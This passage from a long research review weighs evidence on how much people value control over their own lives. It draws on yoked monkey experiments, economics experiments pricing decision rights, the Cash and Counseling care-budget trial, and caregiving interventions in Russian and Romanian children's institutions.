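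The yoked groups come closest to life under a generous custodian. The yoked monkeys had more good things than the monkeys in the standard cage but no control over them, and on most measures the extra supply made no difference. Similarly, pleasant visits did little good for the residents in Schulz's random group, who could neither choose nor predict them. Both comparisons are small, though. The monkey study compared eight yoked animals with four in the standard cage, and finding no difference between such small groups is weak evidence that none exists.

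The monkey study avoids one problem of the plant study, in which the speeches may have affected how competent residents felt. The monkeys received no such speeches, so stigma cannot explain the difference between the groups.

The small number of groups is a more serious weakness than the small number of monkeys. One fearful or aggressive monkey can change how all four in its group behave. With two master groups and two yoked groups, both master groups would do better than both yoked groups one time in six even if control made no difference. The Connecticut study had a worse version of this problem because it compared only two floors.

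Roma, Champoux and Suomi (2006), in *Environmental Control, Social Context, and Individual Differences in Behavioral and Cortisol Responses*, ran a later version with 12 infants. For 12 weeks, the masters could press a lever for food treats, while the yoked infants received treats regardless of what they did. At five months, the researchers put the infants in an unfamiliar place and measured their activity and their cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress. In support of the earlier experiment, the masters were more active and their cortisol reacted less, but only when they faced the new place alone. Perhaps companions reassured the yoked infants enough to make up for their lack of control.

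Roma and colleagues also found that infants who pressed the lever more were more active in the new place and showed a smaller cortisol response. More practice at control may bring more benefit, but it is equally possible that bold infants press levers more and are bold elsewhere too, which would be a selection effect within the experiment.

Several things limit what these animals can tell us about adult people:

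- Infancy is when a monkey learns whether its actions have effects. An adult has already learned this. She may keep the confidence that came with it after losing control, or may mind the loss more because she knows what she is missing.
- The yoked monkeys never had control of their treats, so nobody took it away from them. Most people in custody have had control and lost it.
- Fear of a robot and willingness to explore are signs of confidence, and a timid monkey in a safe cage may still be content.
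- Neither experiment included a group that got a signal before each delivery, so neither can separate control from predictability.

The lack of a signal before each treat matters most here, because Schulz found that predictability was enough to produce the whole benefit. With a signal, such as a light, the yoked monkeys might have been as bold as the masters.

### Betting on oneself at a cost

Economists have instead asked what adults will give up to keep control. But people may hold on to a decision because they expect to decide well, just as a driver may refuse to hand over the wheel because she thinks she is the better driver. To measure the intrinsic value of control, an experimenter has to find out what people expect from each option, and then see whether they choose control even when they expect it to pay less.

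Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, did this with a quiz. Each participant had an anonymous partner who would take a different quiz. She saw each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds, which was enough to judge its difficulty but rarely enough to find the answer. She then estimated the chance that whoever had to answer it would get it right. The 2012 working paper describes the procedure in detail.

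A payment rule gave participants a reason to estimate honestly. The computer drew a random percentage. If the participant's estimate was higher than the draw, she would get $20 for a correct answer. Otherwise, she got a lottery ticket whose chance of paying $20 was the percentage drawn. Suppose she thought the chance of a correct answer was 50% but claimed 70%. If the computer drew 60%, she would have a 50% chance of getting $20 instead of the 60% chance the lottery ticket would have given her.

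The participant then made ten choices between two bets. One bet paid $20 if she answered a particular question correctly, and the other paid $20 if her partner answered a different question correctly. The screen showed her earlier estimates of both chances. Someone interested only in money would always pick the bet she had rated more likely to pay, even if her estimates were wrong, so overconfidence could not be mistaken for a preference for control.

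Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices, though by their own estimates this would have earned them the most in 56.4%. Owens and colleagues calculate that the average participant would give up between 8% and 15% of the expected earnings from a bet to keep control of it. The working paper reports somewhat different percentages for the choices but the same 8% to 15% range, which equals $0.62 to $1.19 per bet.

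Participants varied a good deal around this average. In the working paper, 69 participants chose as if they had a fixed price for control. By the stricter of two methods of estimating it, that price was zero for 45 of them, while 18 would pay to bet on themselves and six would pay to avoid it. The 15% figure comes from the looser method, and is partly the result of assigning a positive price to people who never gave up any expected money. Cost also affected participants' choices. They almost always took the better bet when the two chances differed by more than 20 percentage points.

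People may also have bet on themselves because they were more confident in estimating their own chances than a stranger's. To check this, Owens and colleagues gave some participants extra information, including the partner's score on a practice quiz and how often earlier participants had answered the question correctly. In this condition the overall excess of bets on oneself fell to 0.4 percentage points, but the average price per person was higher than in the basic condition. Owens and colleagues attribute the fall to a few people who repeatedly bet on their partners, and conclude that uncertainty about the partner does not explain the premium. That conclusion is shaky because the condition had only 26 participants and the two measures moved in opposite directions.

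### Keeping a decision or handing it over

Betting on oneself means relying on one's own skill, which is a little different from deciding. Bartling and colleagues designed a task closer to handing a decision to someone else. One participant, the principal, picks one of two projects and an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. More effort costs more. The principal can instead leave both choices to another participant, the agent, who usually earns more from the project the principal likes less. The principal names a minimum effort, and if the agent's chosen effort reaches it, the agent decides and pays for the effort. Otherwise the principal does both.

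In one of the games, the principal gets 220 points if her preferred project succeeds, 190 if the agent's preferred project succeeds, and 100 if the project fails. Effort $e$ costs $0.01e^2$. Her average earnings are then

$$\text{keeping the decision: } 100 + 1.2e - 0.01e^2 \qquad \text{handing it over: } 100 + 0.9e$$

If the principal keeps the decision, she does best with an effort of 60, which earns her 136 points on average. Handing it over earns her the same if the agent's effort is 40, so a principal who cared only about her average earnings would name 40 as the minimum effort. If she names 65 instead, she is treating a handover worth 158.5 points as no better than a decision worth 136. The difference of about 17% is the extra she wants for giving up control.

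Real principals may dislike risk or care what the agent earns, and either could shift the minimum they name. The second part of the experiment deals with this. The researchers turn each principal's own choices into two lotteries, one with the payoffs and chances of keeping the decision and one with those of handing it over at her stated minimum. Nobody delegates anything in this part. The principal just states the smallest sure payment she would accept in place of each lottery. If only payoffs mattered to her, the two payments would be equal, because she chose the minimum herself. The intrinsic value of the decision is the gap between them:

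$$\text{intrinsic value} = \frac{\text{payment for the handover lottery} - \text{payment for the keeping lottery}}{\text{payment for the keeping lottery}}$$

Bartling and colleagues found an average gap of 16.7%. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with the original instructions and software and found a gap of 17.0%.

Buffat and colleagues also had pairs of people act as the principal and agree on every choice. The average was again similar, at 17.6%, but it was 8.6% among the 21 pairs who reported no trouble deciding together and 38.7% among the nine in which someone felt excluded or gave up. The published version, *The intrinsic value of decision rights* (2023), calls this analysis exploratory, and nine pairs is a small sample. Still, the difference suggests that how much people value control depends on the circumstances in which they decide.

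Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, ran the experiment in France and Japan to find out why people want control. Some principals faced a human agent, and others faced a computer program that always chose the project that favored the agent and set its effort at random. People who mainly dislike being subject to someone else's will, or who enjoy power over others, should care less about keeping a decision from a program. French principals valued control at about 41 points when facing a person and 37 when facing the program, while Japanese principals valued it at about 19 and 41. The researchers conclude that people want to carry out their own decisions, whoever or whatever would otherwise decide. If so, replacing human staff with a machine would not remove the intrinsic value of control.

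| Experiment | Participants | Average price of control |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | American students | 8% to 15% |
| Bartling and colleagues | Swiss participants | 16.7% |
| Buffat and colleagues | Individuals in Cologne | 17.0% |
| Ferreira and colleagues | French and Japanese students | 13% to 25% |

The percentages have slightly different bases, so small differences between the rows mean little. Studies using other methods also find a positive value. Meemann (2023), in *On the economic value of decision rights*, used a different two-stage experiment and found that the value varied with the stakes, the risk and whether people stood to gain or lose. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, studied large samples of the general population in nine countries, rather than students, and found that a preference for making one's own choice was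 widespread but differed greatly between countries.

Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, developed a method that removes any practical benefit from choosing. Most participants still wanted to choose, but a substantial minority preferred not to. An average price of 17% therefore doesn't mean that everyone would lose something if they lost control, and some people might be relieved.

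### From the price of one decision to a life without decisions

These experiments show fairly convincingly that many people place some intrinsic value on control, but they give a poor idea of how much harm a lifetime without it would do. The first problem is that the participants always decided for themselves whether to hand over control, and the principal even set the terms. Similarly, a woman who hires an accountant gives up many decisions about her taxes, but she picked him and can fire him. People in custody have no such choice, and the price people put on giving up control voluntarily need not resemble the harm of having it taken away.

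The participants gave up a few points or dollars in a session of an hour or two, and they kept control of everything else in their lives. Multiplying the price of one decision by the number of decisions in a lifetime would not show what all of them are worth together, because the value of a decision probably depends on how many others a person has left. Losing the last choice may matter far more than losing one in a thousand. Multiplying could also give too high a figure, if people care about a few important choices and would gladly hand over the rest.

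Finally, a price measures how much people want something, and people sometimes want things that don't make them better off. None of these experiments tested whether participants who kept control were happier a month later, or whether those who gave it up got used to it. Schulz measured wellbeing, and the residents who chose their visiting times did no better than those who merely knew them. Residents in the predictable group might well have paid to set the times themselves without becoming any happier.

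## Disabled people who managed their own care budget

Schulz's residents decided when a student would visit. For someone who needs help to wash, dress and get out of bed, deciding who comes and when affects much more of the day. The Cash and Counseling program let disabled people in Arkansas, Florida and New Jersey make that decision, and a randomized trial with 5,581 adults tested the effects. A trial this large avoids most of the small-study problems of the plant experiment. *Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Foster and colleagues, 2007) reports the findings in a journal article, and *Effect of Consumer Direction on Adults' Personal Care and Well-Being* (Carlson, Dale and colleagues, 2005) gives the full tables.

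### How the allowance worked

Everyone in the trial qualified for care at home under Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In Arkansas and New Jersey, participants were adults with physical disabilities, and some also had cognitive disabilities. In Florida, nearly 90% of participants under 60 had developmental disabilities. Arkansas also admitted people who had not yet received any Medicaid personal care. No state screened applicants for their ability to manage a budget.

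After a first interview, a lottery put half the applicants in each state in an allowance group and half in an agency group. The agency group got the usual service, in which a home care agency picked the workers, set their schedules and supervised them. People in the allowance group could take a monthly sum instead and hire whomever they liked, including relatives, although Arkansas ruled out spouses and legal guardians. They could also spend the money on equipment or on adapting their homes. The median monthly allowance was $313 in Arkansas, $829 for adults in Florida and $1,097 in New Jersey.

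This control had limits. Each person needed an approved spending plan, and purchases had to relate to the disability, though the states accepted microwave ovens and washing machines. A bookkeeping service checked time sheets before paying workers, and counselors gave advice and watched for abuse. Participants could name a representative, such as a relative, to make decisions for them, and could return to agency care at any time.

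The states based the allowance on what agency care would have cost, so on paper the trial gave people control while holding spending on their care roughly fixed. This is close to what measuring the direct effect requires.

### Results after nine months

Interviewers completed surveys for 4,751 people nine months after the lottery. Each pair of percentages in the table lists the allowance group first and the agency group second.

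| | Surveyed | Very satisfied with life | Very satisfied with care arrangements | Unmet need for help with daily activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, under 65 | 473 | 43 / 23 | 71 / 42 | 26 / 41 |
| Arkansas, 65 and over | 1,266 | 56 / 37 | 68 / 54 | 36 / 37 |
| New Jersey, under 65 | 682 | 38 / 21 | 52 / 35 | 46 / 55 |
| New Jersey, 65 and over | 783 | 47 / 25 | 57 / 37 | 44 / 58 |
| Florida, under 60 | 811 | 64 / 50 | 68 / 48 | 27 / 34 |
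| Florida, 60 and over | 736 | 36 / 28 | 50 / 47 | 43 / 47 |

The differences in life satisfaction are statistically significant in all six groups, though barely so among older Floridians. Older Floridians showed no significant improvement in the other two columns, and older Arkansans showed none in unmet needs for help with daily activities.

Critics had feared that untrained workers would put people at risk. Carlson and colleagues compared 11 measures of health and injury, such as falls, bedsores and infections, in each of the six groups. Of these 66 comparisons, 12 were significant at the 5% level, and the allowance group did better in all 12. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they would probably not all favor the same group.

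These figures cover everyone in the allowance group, including many who were not receiving an allowance. At nine months, 72% to 77% of those still living at home in Arkansas were receiving it, compared with 61% in New Jersey, 54% of younger Floridians and 39% of older ones. If the offer did nothing for the rest, dividing each difference in life satisfaction by the share receiving the allowance gives the effect on recipients. These effects range from 20 to 36 percentage points, and four of the six are between 25 and 27. Florida's weaker results may therefore mostly reflect the smaller share of people there who received the allowance.

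It is less clear whose control increased. Among younger Floridians, 86% had named a representative when they enrolled, as had 71% of older Floridians and about half of older Arkansans. For many of these people, the program may have moved decisions from an agency to a relative, which may well be an improvement but does not restore their autonomy. Other people answered 83% of the surveys for younger Floridians, so the life satisfaction in that row is largely a relative's or helper's opinion.

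### What else the allowance changed

Controlling their own budget made people more likely to have any paid help. Among younger Arkansans, 95% of the allowance group had a paid worker at nine months, compared with 68% of the agency group. The gap was 12 to 15 percentage points in four of the other groups and 3 points among older Floridians. Arkansas was short of home care workers, and according to *The Effects of Cash and Counseling on Personal Care Services*, agency clients who did get paid help there received only two-thirds of the services they were entitled to. The Arkansas trial therefore partly compared people who had both control and care with people who had little of either.

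Spending also diverged between the groups. Brown, Carlson and colleagues (2007) found in *Cash & Counseling*, the evaluators' final report, that personal care in Arkansas cost Medicaid about twice as much for the allowance group as for the agency group during the first year. In Florida, counselors raised many people's budgets while drawing up spending plans. Younger adults there received 20% to 30% more than their original care plans authorized, and the agency group had no similar opportunity for an increase.

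The extra money did not buy more hours of care overall. Paid hours rose significantly in four of the six groups, by 5 to 11 hours per two weeks, but unpaid hours fell by at least as much. Younger Arkansans in the allowance group received 97 hours of care in two weeks, compared with 120 in the agency group, but were far more satisfied.

The bigger change was in who did the paid work. In both Arkansas and New Jersey, 57% of older people who used the allowance to hire someone hired a son or daughter. More than two-thirds of all directly hired workers had already been caring for the person unpaid. The allowance therefore brought money into many families. *The Effects and Costs of Personalized Budgets for People with Disabilities*, a systematic review, describes lower emotional, physical and financial strain among caregivers in the Arkansas allowance group. Easing a daughter's money worries may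 make her better company and may also reduce her mother's worry.

In Arkansas, people in the allowance group also reported less neglect. Among younger people with paid help, 14% of the allowance group said that a paid caregiver had neglected them, compared with 34% of the agency group. Among older people, the figures were 11% and 26%. Neglect was also significantly less common in the allowance group in New Jersey, but not in Florida.

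Some of this improvement is the instrumental value of control, but some of it could have come without giving clients control. A state could let agencies hire clients' daughters, or raise everyone's budget by a quarter, and still leave all the decisions to the agency. We can't tell from the trial how much either policy would have achieved.

### Comparing only people who had paid care

Leaving out people who had no paid help narrows the question. Among those who had it, 96% of younger Arkansans in the allowance group were very satisfied with how their workers helped with daily activities, compared with 76% in the agency group. The gap was 20 points among older people in New Jersey and a non-significant 4 points among older Floridians.

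The lottery no longer guarantees that the people in this comparison are alike. Those with paid care in the allowance group include people whom an agency would have left without help, perhaps because they lived far from town or were hard to look after. Of every 100 younger Arkansans in the allowance group, about 95 had paid care, and about 91 of those were very satisfied with it. To see how much the difference between the groups could matter, suppose that 68 of the 95 would have had paid care from an agency anyway, and that all four who were less than very satisfied were among them. Then 64 of the 68, or 94%, were very satisfied, which is still 18 percentage points above the agency group.

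The same worst-case calculation leaves a positive gap in the other five groups, from 4 points among older Floridians to 25 among younger Floridians. It assumes that the offer of an allowance did not cause anyone to lose paid care, and it ignores sampling error. With those caveats, differences in who had paid help cannot explain the higher satisfaction with that help.

Missing answers are a more troublesome problem, because interviewers skipped questions about care when the person answering for a participant was also a paid caregiver. This happened much more often in the allowance group. The satisfaction results for older Arkansans cover at most 872 of the 1,266 people surveyed. People whose paid caregivers answered for them were probably frailer than average, so leaving them out may make the allowance group's results look better than they were. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that their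 estimates for unmet needs may be somewhat too favorable for this reason.

Brown and colleagues also adjusted for the amount of care, measured as the ratio of benefits received to benefits expected. They concluded that extra benefits were not the only cause, because the allowance group still did better. This is reasonable evidence, but the lottery affected that ratio too. An agency client who got every hour in her plan may have had a determined son phoning the agency, while someone with an allowance could get the full amount without that help. Comparing people with the same ratio could therefore mean comparing agency clients who had more family support with allowance recipients who had less.

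Even after a perfect adjustment for the amount of care, its quality could still differ. After interviewing participants, Brown and colleagues attributed the remaining advantage to better and more efficient help. The comparison among people with paid care supports the same explanation. It is good evidence that people who choose their own helpers get help they like better, but it provides little evidence about how much choosing itself matters when the help is the same.

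Among older Floridians, the lottery's allowance and agency groups came closest to receiving the same care. Nearly everyone in both groups had paid help, and satisfaction with care arrangements hardly differed, but 36% of the allowance group were very satisfied with life, compared with 28% of the agency group. This may be a direct benefit of control, but the evidence is weak because the p-value was 0.049 and the share who were dissatisfied with life was almost the same in both groups (32% and 33%). People in the allowance group were also more satisfied with their relationships with paid caregivers, so the two groups' care was not entirely the same.

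A version of the yoked design would answer the question better. The state would pay the same relatives for the same hours in both groups, but only one group would direct the work.

### Personal budgets since the trial

Self-directed care has spread widely since then. In *Participant and Caregiver Views of Self-Direction of Home and Community Services*, Mahoney and Putnam (2019) put the number of people managing their own services in the United States at over 1.1 million. But newer studies offer less support for a large gain in wellbeing.

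*The effects of Direct Payments on the well-being of older adults* (2025) compared older people in England who received money to arrange their own care with similar people who used managed services. Among the 568 people in the study, those with direct payments were 20 percentage points less likely to have unmet needs. They also had slightly higher quality of life and slightly more depressive symptoms, but neither difference was statistically significant. The study matched people instead of assigning them at random, so other differences between the groups could explain these results. If they don't, the results suggest that a personal budget can improve care without much change in how people feel.

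Riches, Parmenter and colleagues (2025), in *The Relationship Between Personal Wellbeing, Choice and NDIS Individualised Planning and Support*, surveyed 62 adults with intellectual disabilities in Australia's national program of individual funding. Most had a lot of choice in everyday matters but not in key life decisions. Their average wellbeing was about the same as that of a similar population more than a decade earlier. This is disappointing for a program meant to increase choice, but the survey had no comparison group, and much else may have changed in that time.

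*Using Individual Service Funds (ISFs) to Improve Access to Self-Directed Support* (2025) is more positive, and cites evidence from several countries that self-directed support improves quality of life. It also lists lower staff turnover as a benefit. Keeping the same helper for longer improves care, so these studies may have the same difficulty as the American trial.

### Gaining control and losing it

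Everyone in the American trial lived at home and had volunteered for more control. About 6% to 10% of eligible adults enrolled. Within the allowance group, people who had been very satisfied with their paid help at the start were less likely to be receiving the allowance nine months later. Between 21% and 48% of each adult group left the program within a year, some because they were happy with their agency or found it hard to be an employer. The benefits therefore went mainly to people who wanted control and had a use for it, whereas everyone in custody loses control, however much they value it.

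Gaining control probably doesn't affect a person by the same amount as losing it, because her history matters. A woman who has had agency care for ten years may have stopped expecting to choose her helper, so a budget comes as a pleasant surprise, while someone who has just lost that choice still remembers having it. Carlson and colleagues also warn that novelty may have raised satisfaction in the first nine months, though people might manage their care better with practice.

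The agency group suffered a kind of loss, because its members had asked for an allowance and been refused. Brown and colleagues describe them as "often terribly disappointed". If disappointment lowered their answers, the trial exaggerated the benefit of control. The figures on satisfaction with care show little sign of this. Before the lottery, between 15% and 36% of people with paid services were dissatisfied with their care arrangements, depending on which of six groups they belonged to. Nine months later, the share among people in the agency group was lower in all six, at 10% to 31%. However, the two surveys did not cover exactly the same people, and disappointment could still have affected how the agency group's members rated their lives.

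The agency group also kept a great deal of control, since they lived in their own homes and could turn a worker away at the door. The trial tested the effect of adding control over a care budget to an ordinary life, whereas a locked ward or a prison takes away most of that life. Even a trial in which people lost a care budget would come closer to testing the effects of lost autonomy. More than a million Americans now manage their own services, so a state that had to shrink its program could choose by lottery who went back to an agency, and then follow both groups.

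## Children's institutions in Russia and Romania: changing the quality of care

In the Cash and Counseling trial, people gained control over their care, but the care also changed. In some research on children's homes, by contrast, researchers improve the care while adults continue to make all the decisions.

### Three levels of institution

Megan Gunnar, a developmental psychologist at the University of Minnesota, sorted children's institutions into three levels, which van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, in *Children in Institutional Care*, describe as follows:

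1. Homes that fail to meet children's needs for health care, food, stimulation and relationships.
2. Homes that provide adequate food and health care, but not stimulation or relationships.
3. Homes that meet every need except the need for stable, long-term relationships with the same caregivers.

Van IJzendoorn and colleagues suggest adding a fourth level for homes that provide stable caregivers and lack only ordinary family life. Some SOS Children's Villages may qualify, because the same caregiver looks after six to eight children in a house around the clock.

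The Metera Babies Center in Athens was a level 2 home. Its food and health care were adequate, but it neglected infants in other ways. They spent 17.5 hours a day in bed and 3.5 hours playing, and each caregiver on duty looked after four to six of them.

The London nurseries of the 1960s illustrate level 3. The psychologist Barbara Tizard followed 65 children who had entered them at or soon after birth. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, 2005) summarizes their outcomes. Between the ages of two and four, 24 children were adopted, 15 returned to their birth families and 26 stayed. At age four, eight of the 26 were withdrawn and unresponsive, and showed no attachment to any particular person.

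The lack of lasting relationships may have caused this, but so may selection. According to The Therapeutic Care Journal's *Adoption*, a summary of Tizard's later book, most of the children had been offered for adoption, but over half had not found a family because of supposed "imperfections" or gaps in their histories. Withdrawn toddlers may also attract fewer adopters, which would leave more of them in the nurseries.

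Larger comparisons have the same weakness. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite an analysis of 75 studies in 19 countries, in which children in institutions had an average IQ or equivalent score of 84, compared with 104 for children in families. They also report that about 73% of institutionalized children showed *disorganized attachment*, compared with 15% of children in general. A child with disorganized attachment has no coherent way of reacting when a caregiver leaves and returns. Even without selection, it would be hard to tell from surveys like these which kind of deprivation causes the harm.

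### Three baby homes in St Petersburg

In the early 2000s, a Russian and American team changed the care in St Petersburg's baby homes, state institutions for children up to age four, to see how it affected the children's development. In *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development*, Groark, McCall and colleagues (2003) judged the food, medicine, safety, toys and staffing levels adequate by American standards. But stimulation and relationships were poor, which makes these level 2 homes.

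During a three-hour observation, caregivers talked to infants for about 13 minutes and left crying unanswered for 10 to 12 minutes. They fed, bathed and put to bed a whole group of children on one schedule, whether or not a child was tired. Many toys sat on shelves out of reach. Staff worked long shifts followed by days off, and children moved to new rooms and caregivers several times before they were two, so a child might meet 60 to 100 caregivers in that time. Caregivers also kept their distance on purpose, partly to avoid the pain when a child left.

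The team treated the three homes differently. One home carried on as before. In another, caregivers received 25 working days of training, which encouraged them to be warm, to respond to what a child was doing and to value independence over obedience. The remaining home received the training and also changed how it organized care:

- Staff divided each group of 12 to 14 children into two groups of six or seven.
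- Each small group had two primary caregivers with staggered shifts, so that at least one of them was there every day.
- Children stayed in the same group as they grew older, so infants, toddlers and disabled children lived together.
- Caregivers and children had an hour to play together every morning and every afternoon, without visitors.

Food and medical care stayed the same. Groark and McCall (2011) report in *Improving Institutions* that even after the changes, children met an average of 32 caregivers in their first 19 months, which they call "better but still too many".

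### Growth, development and attachment

The team measured development with a *developmental quotient*, which is the age at which a typical child has the same skills, divided by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A one-year-old with a quotient of 57 has the skills of a typical seven-month-old. Groark and McCall report that the average quotient in the fully changed home rose from 57 to 92, and that the average for disabled children there rose from 23 to 42. They think the first increase may be the largest improvement in general behavioral development ever reported. But the test's norms came from a small American sample in 1988, so a score of 92 does not show that the children had almost caught up with Russian children in families.

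Children in the fully changed home also gained more height, weight and chest circumference than children in a home without the program. *The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children* (Groark, Groza and colleagues, 2012) uses the term *psychosocial growth failure* for poor growth that results from a lack of responsive care. The St Petersburg results support this idea, since the kitchens served the same food as before. However, the children may have eaten more of it, because a caregiver feeding two infants has more time for each than one feeding a roomful.

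A smaller project in Kazakhstan had broadly similar results. *Case report* (McCall, Groark and colleagues, 2022) describes similar changes in two institutions, again with no change in food or medical care. Six infants entered the fully changed wards before their first birthday and stayed at least four months. Four of them gained 1.5 to 2 standard deviations in height relative to other children their age, a very large gain. Among five children who entered later, only two clearly gained. The children were not randomly assigned, and McCall and colleagues did not know exactly how staff had picked them for the new wards, so this adds only a little support.

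In *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience* (2018), Hawk, McCall and colleagues later reanalyzed the St Petersburg scores of 285 children without serious disabilities. The table gives the monthly change in developmental quotient during the first year for children who entered soon after birth, compared with children in the home that did not change its care.

| | Training only | Training and new organization |
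|---|---|---|
| Personal and social skills | +3.3 | +5.3 |
| Communication | +2.5 | +4.4 |
| Cognitive skills | +3.2 | +1.9 |

The difference between the two treated homes is statistically significant only for personal and social skills. Hawk and colleagues infer that responsive caregivers matter more for thinking, and that seeing the same caregivers matters more for social development. The first inference is uncertain because an earlier analysis had found few benefits from training alone. The second is plausible, but caregivers in the reorganized home also became more responsive, scoring higher on an observation checklist of their behavior than those who had received only the training, perhaps because it is easier to respond to six children than to twelve. The extra social gains could therefore come from better interactions as well as from seeing the same caregivers.

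Children in the fully changed home also had more organized attachments to their caregivers. Warner's *Caregiver-child interaction, caregiver transitions, and group size as mediators* tested possible reasons for this in a mediation analysis of 163 children aged 11 to 19 months. The quality of interaction and the number of changes of caregiver fully mediated the difference in attachment between this home and the untreated one, meaning that no significant difference remained after accounting for them. Group size did not explain the difference, and none of the three factors explained the gains in growth. This fits the idea that children need familiar adults who respond to them, but caregivers were not randomly assigned to individual children. An infant who smiles and reaches out may get better interactions and also form attachments more easily.

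### One home per treatment

The three homes were not randomly assigned to their conditions. An energetic director could make a home both better at caring for children and more willing to try something new. Even with random assignment, there would have been only one home in each condition, much like the two floors of the Connecticut nursing home. If the homes differed only for reasons unrelated to the program, the fully changed home would still come out best one time in three.

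Soon after arrival, children in both treated homes scored about 15 points lower for personal and social skills than children in the untreated home. Children with very low scores tend to rise towards the average anyway, which might explain why those in the treated homes caught up. It would not explain why children in the fully changed home overtook the untreated group by about 15 points within six months.

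Comparing the fully changed home with its own past gives stronger evidence. Before the changes, the team tested children of all ages there and used the results to predict how each child would have scored at a later age without the program. Groark, McCall and colleagues then compared these predictions with actual scores after 4 to 16 months of the new care:

| | Children | Expected score | Actual score | Difference |
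|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typically developing | 59 | 208 | 228 | +10% |
| Moderate disability | 23 | 213 | 245 | +15% |
| Severe disability | 27 | 107 | 149 | +40% |

These are raw test scores, so they are not comparable with the developmental quotients. The comparison is within one home, so a permanent difference between the homes could not produce this result. Something else could have improved there at the same time, but it would have had to help severely disabled children most. These children had also been the most neglected, so they had the most to gain from better care. This result and the advantage over the other homes make it likely that the program caused a large part of the improvement, although exactly how much is uncertain.

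The advantage may not fully last. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* followed children from the three homes after they moved to families. It found fewer differences between the groups than expected, though children from the most improved home were less aggressive and less indiscriminately friendly. Good family care may have helped the others catch up.

### Better care without release

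None of the gains in St Petersburg can have come from restored freedom, because the children stayed in custody throughout. They remained in the same building, and adults still decided where they lived, when they ate and who looked after them. Confinement therefore cannot explain the whole gap between children in the unchanged home and children in ordinary families.

The changes did give children a little more control within the home, because the training encouraged caregivers to let them choose activities and to follow their lead in play. More fundamentally, crying and reaching are almost the only ways an infant can influence what happens to her. A caregiver who comes when she cries comforts her and teaches her that her actions have effects. The infant monkeys that controlled their own food supply may have become bold for a similar reason.

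Responsive care and control are therefore difficult to separate at this age. In a yoked experiment, caregivers would have to comfort one baby whenever a different baby cried, which would be cruel and impractical. The St Petersburg results show that children can do much better without leaving an institution, but some of the benefit may have come from having more influence over their caregivers.

### The Bucharest lottery

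Unlike the St Petersburg study, the Bucharest Early Intervention Project assigned children at random. The researchers recruited 136 children from six Romanian institutions at an average age of 22 months. According to *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment*, they drew names from a hat to decide who would go to a foster family and who would get usual care, which at first meant staying in the institution. Foster care barely existed in Bucharest, so the researchers set up and paid for their own network of foster families.

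Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested the participants at age 18. The randomized comparison included 95 of the original 136. Average IQ was 73.5 in the foster group and 64.7 in the usual-care group, and the estimated effect was 9 points after allowing for a few participants who could not complete the test. The 95% confidence interval was about 1 to 17 points, so the trial provides good evidence that foster care helped, though it does not show precisely by how much.

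The 9 points probably understate the benefit of growing up in a good foster family instead of an institution, because the researchers did not stop children in the usual-care group from leaving institutions. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that many of them lived in some kind of family by about age 12. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* reports that some children in the foster group had moved away from their first foster family. Humphreys and colleagues found the largest long-term gains among children with stable placements. However, the researchers did not assign stability by lottery, and children with more difficulties may be more likely to lose a placement.

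In 2023, King and colleagues combined 7,088 measurements from 130 of the children, taken between the ages of 30 months and 16–18 years. Minnis (2023) summarizes the results in *Science Into Policy for the Benefit of Children*. Foster care had a positive overall effect on IQ and physical growth. It also reduced two disorders of attachment and social behavior, along with *internalizing symptoms*, which include anxiety and low mood. It had no effect on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

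Minnis suggests that selection could explain the exception. ADHD is strongly heritable, and parents who had it may have been more likely to give in to pressure to abandon a child. Stigma made that pressure especially strong for Roma families. Institutions would then hold more children with ADHD without having caused it. But early damage that foster care came too late to repair would produce the same pattern, so the trial cannot confirm Minnis's explanation.

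At 18, the foster group still had an average IQ some 21 points below that of a comparison group from the same city who had never lived in an institution, whose average was about 95. It is also difficult to separate selection from early damage in this gap, because the comparison group was not part of the random assignment, and their parents, prenatal care and early nutrition may all have been different.

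### How much of the effect came from caregiving

The lottery determined who was offered a foster family, and moving to one changes many things at once. A toddler gets more attention, different food, another neighborhood and perhaps a better school. She may also be freer to wander around and open cupboards. The 9 points are therefore the combined effect of everything that changed with the move. Unlike the St Petersburg project, the trial did not hold custody fixed.

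To find out how much of the effect came from caregiving, Humphreys and colleagues used mediation analysis. They had rated the quality of each child's care from short observations in early childhood. The calculation is

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{a \times b}{c} = \frac{4.44}{9.00} \approx 49\%$$

Here $a$ is how much the offer of foster care improved caregiving, $b$ is how many more IQ points went with each unit of better caregiving among children in the same group, and $c$ is the total effect on IQ. Attachment security explained 6.42 points, or 71% of the total effect, when it replaced caregiving in the calculation. The two shares add up to 120%, so they cannot be separate parts of the effect. Good caregiving helps a child form a secure attachment, so the two calculations partly count the same benefit.

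The 49% is weaker evidence than the 9 points because the lottery prevents selection bias in $a$ and $c$ but not in $b$. A bright, talkative toddler may get her foster mother to talk to her more and also have a higher IQ at 18, which would make $b$ too large. But short observations are a rough measure of years of care, and such measurement error usually makes $b$ too small, so the true share could be well above or below half.

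Height, weight, head circumference, motor development and the hormonal response to stress did not explain a significant part of the effect. This makes it less likely that the benefit came mainly from better physical health, but Humphreys and colleagues could not rule out effects of nutrition, schools or neighborhoods. Stronger evidence for an effect of caregiving comes from St Petersburg, where better caregiving also went with large gains while the children's food and address stayed the same.

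### Whether rigid routines come from too few staff

Before the changes, children in the St Petersburg institutions had to follow a fixed schedule and got little attention. If staff shortages cause both problems, as they may in nursing homes, researchers studying ordinary institutions will struggle to separate the effects of lost autonomy from those of poor care.

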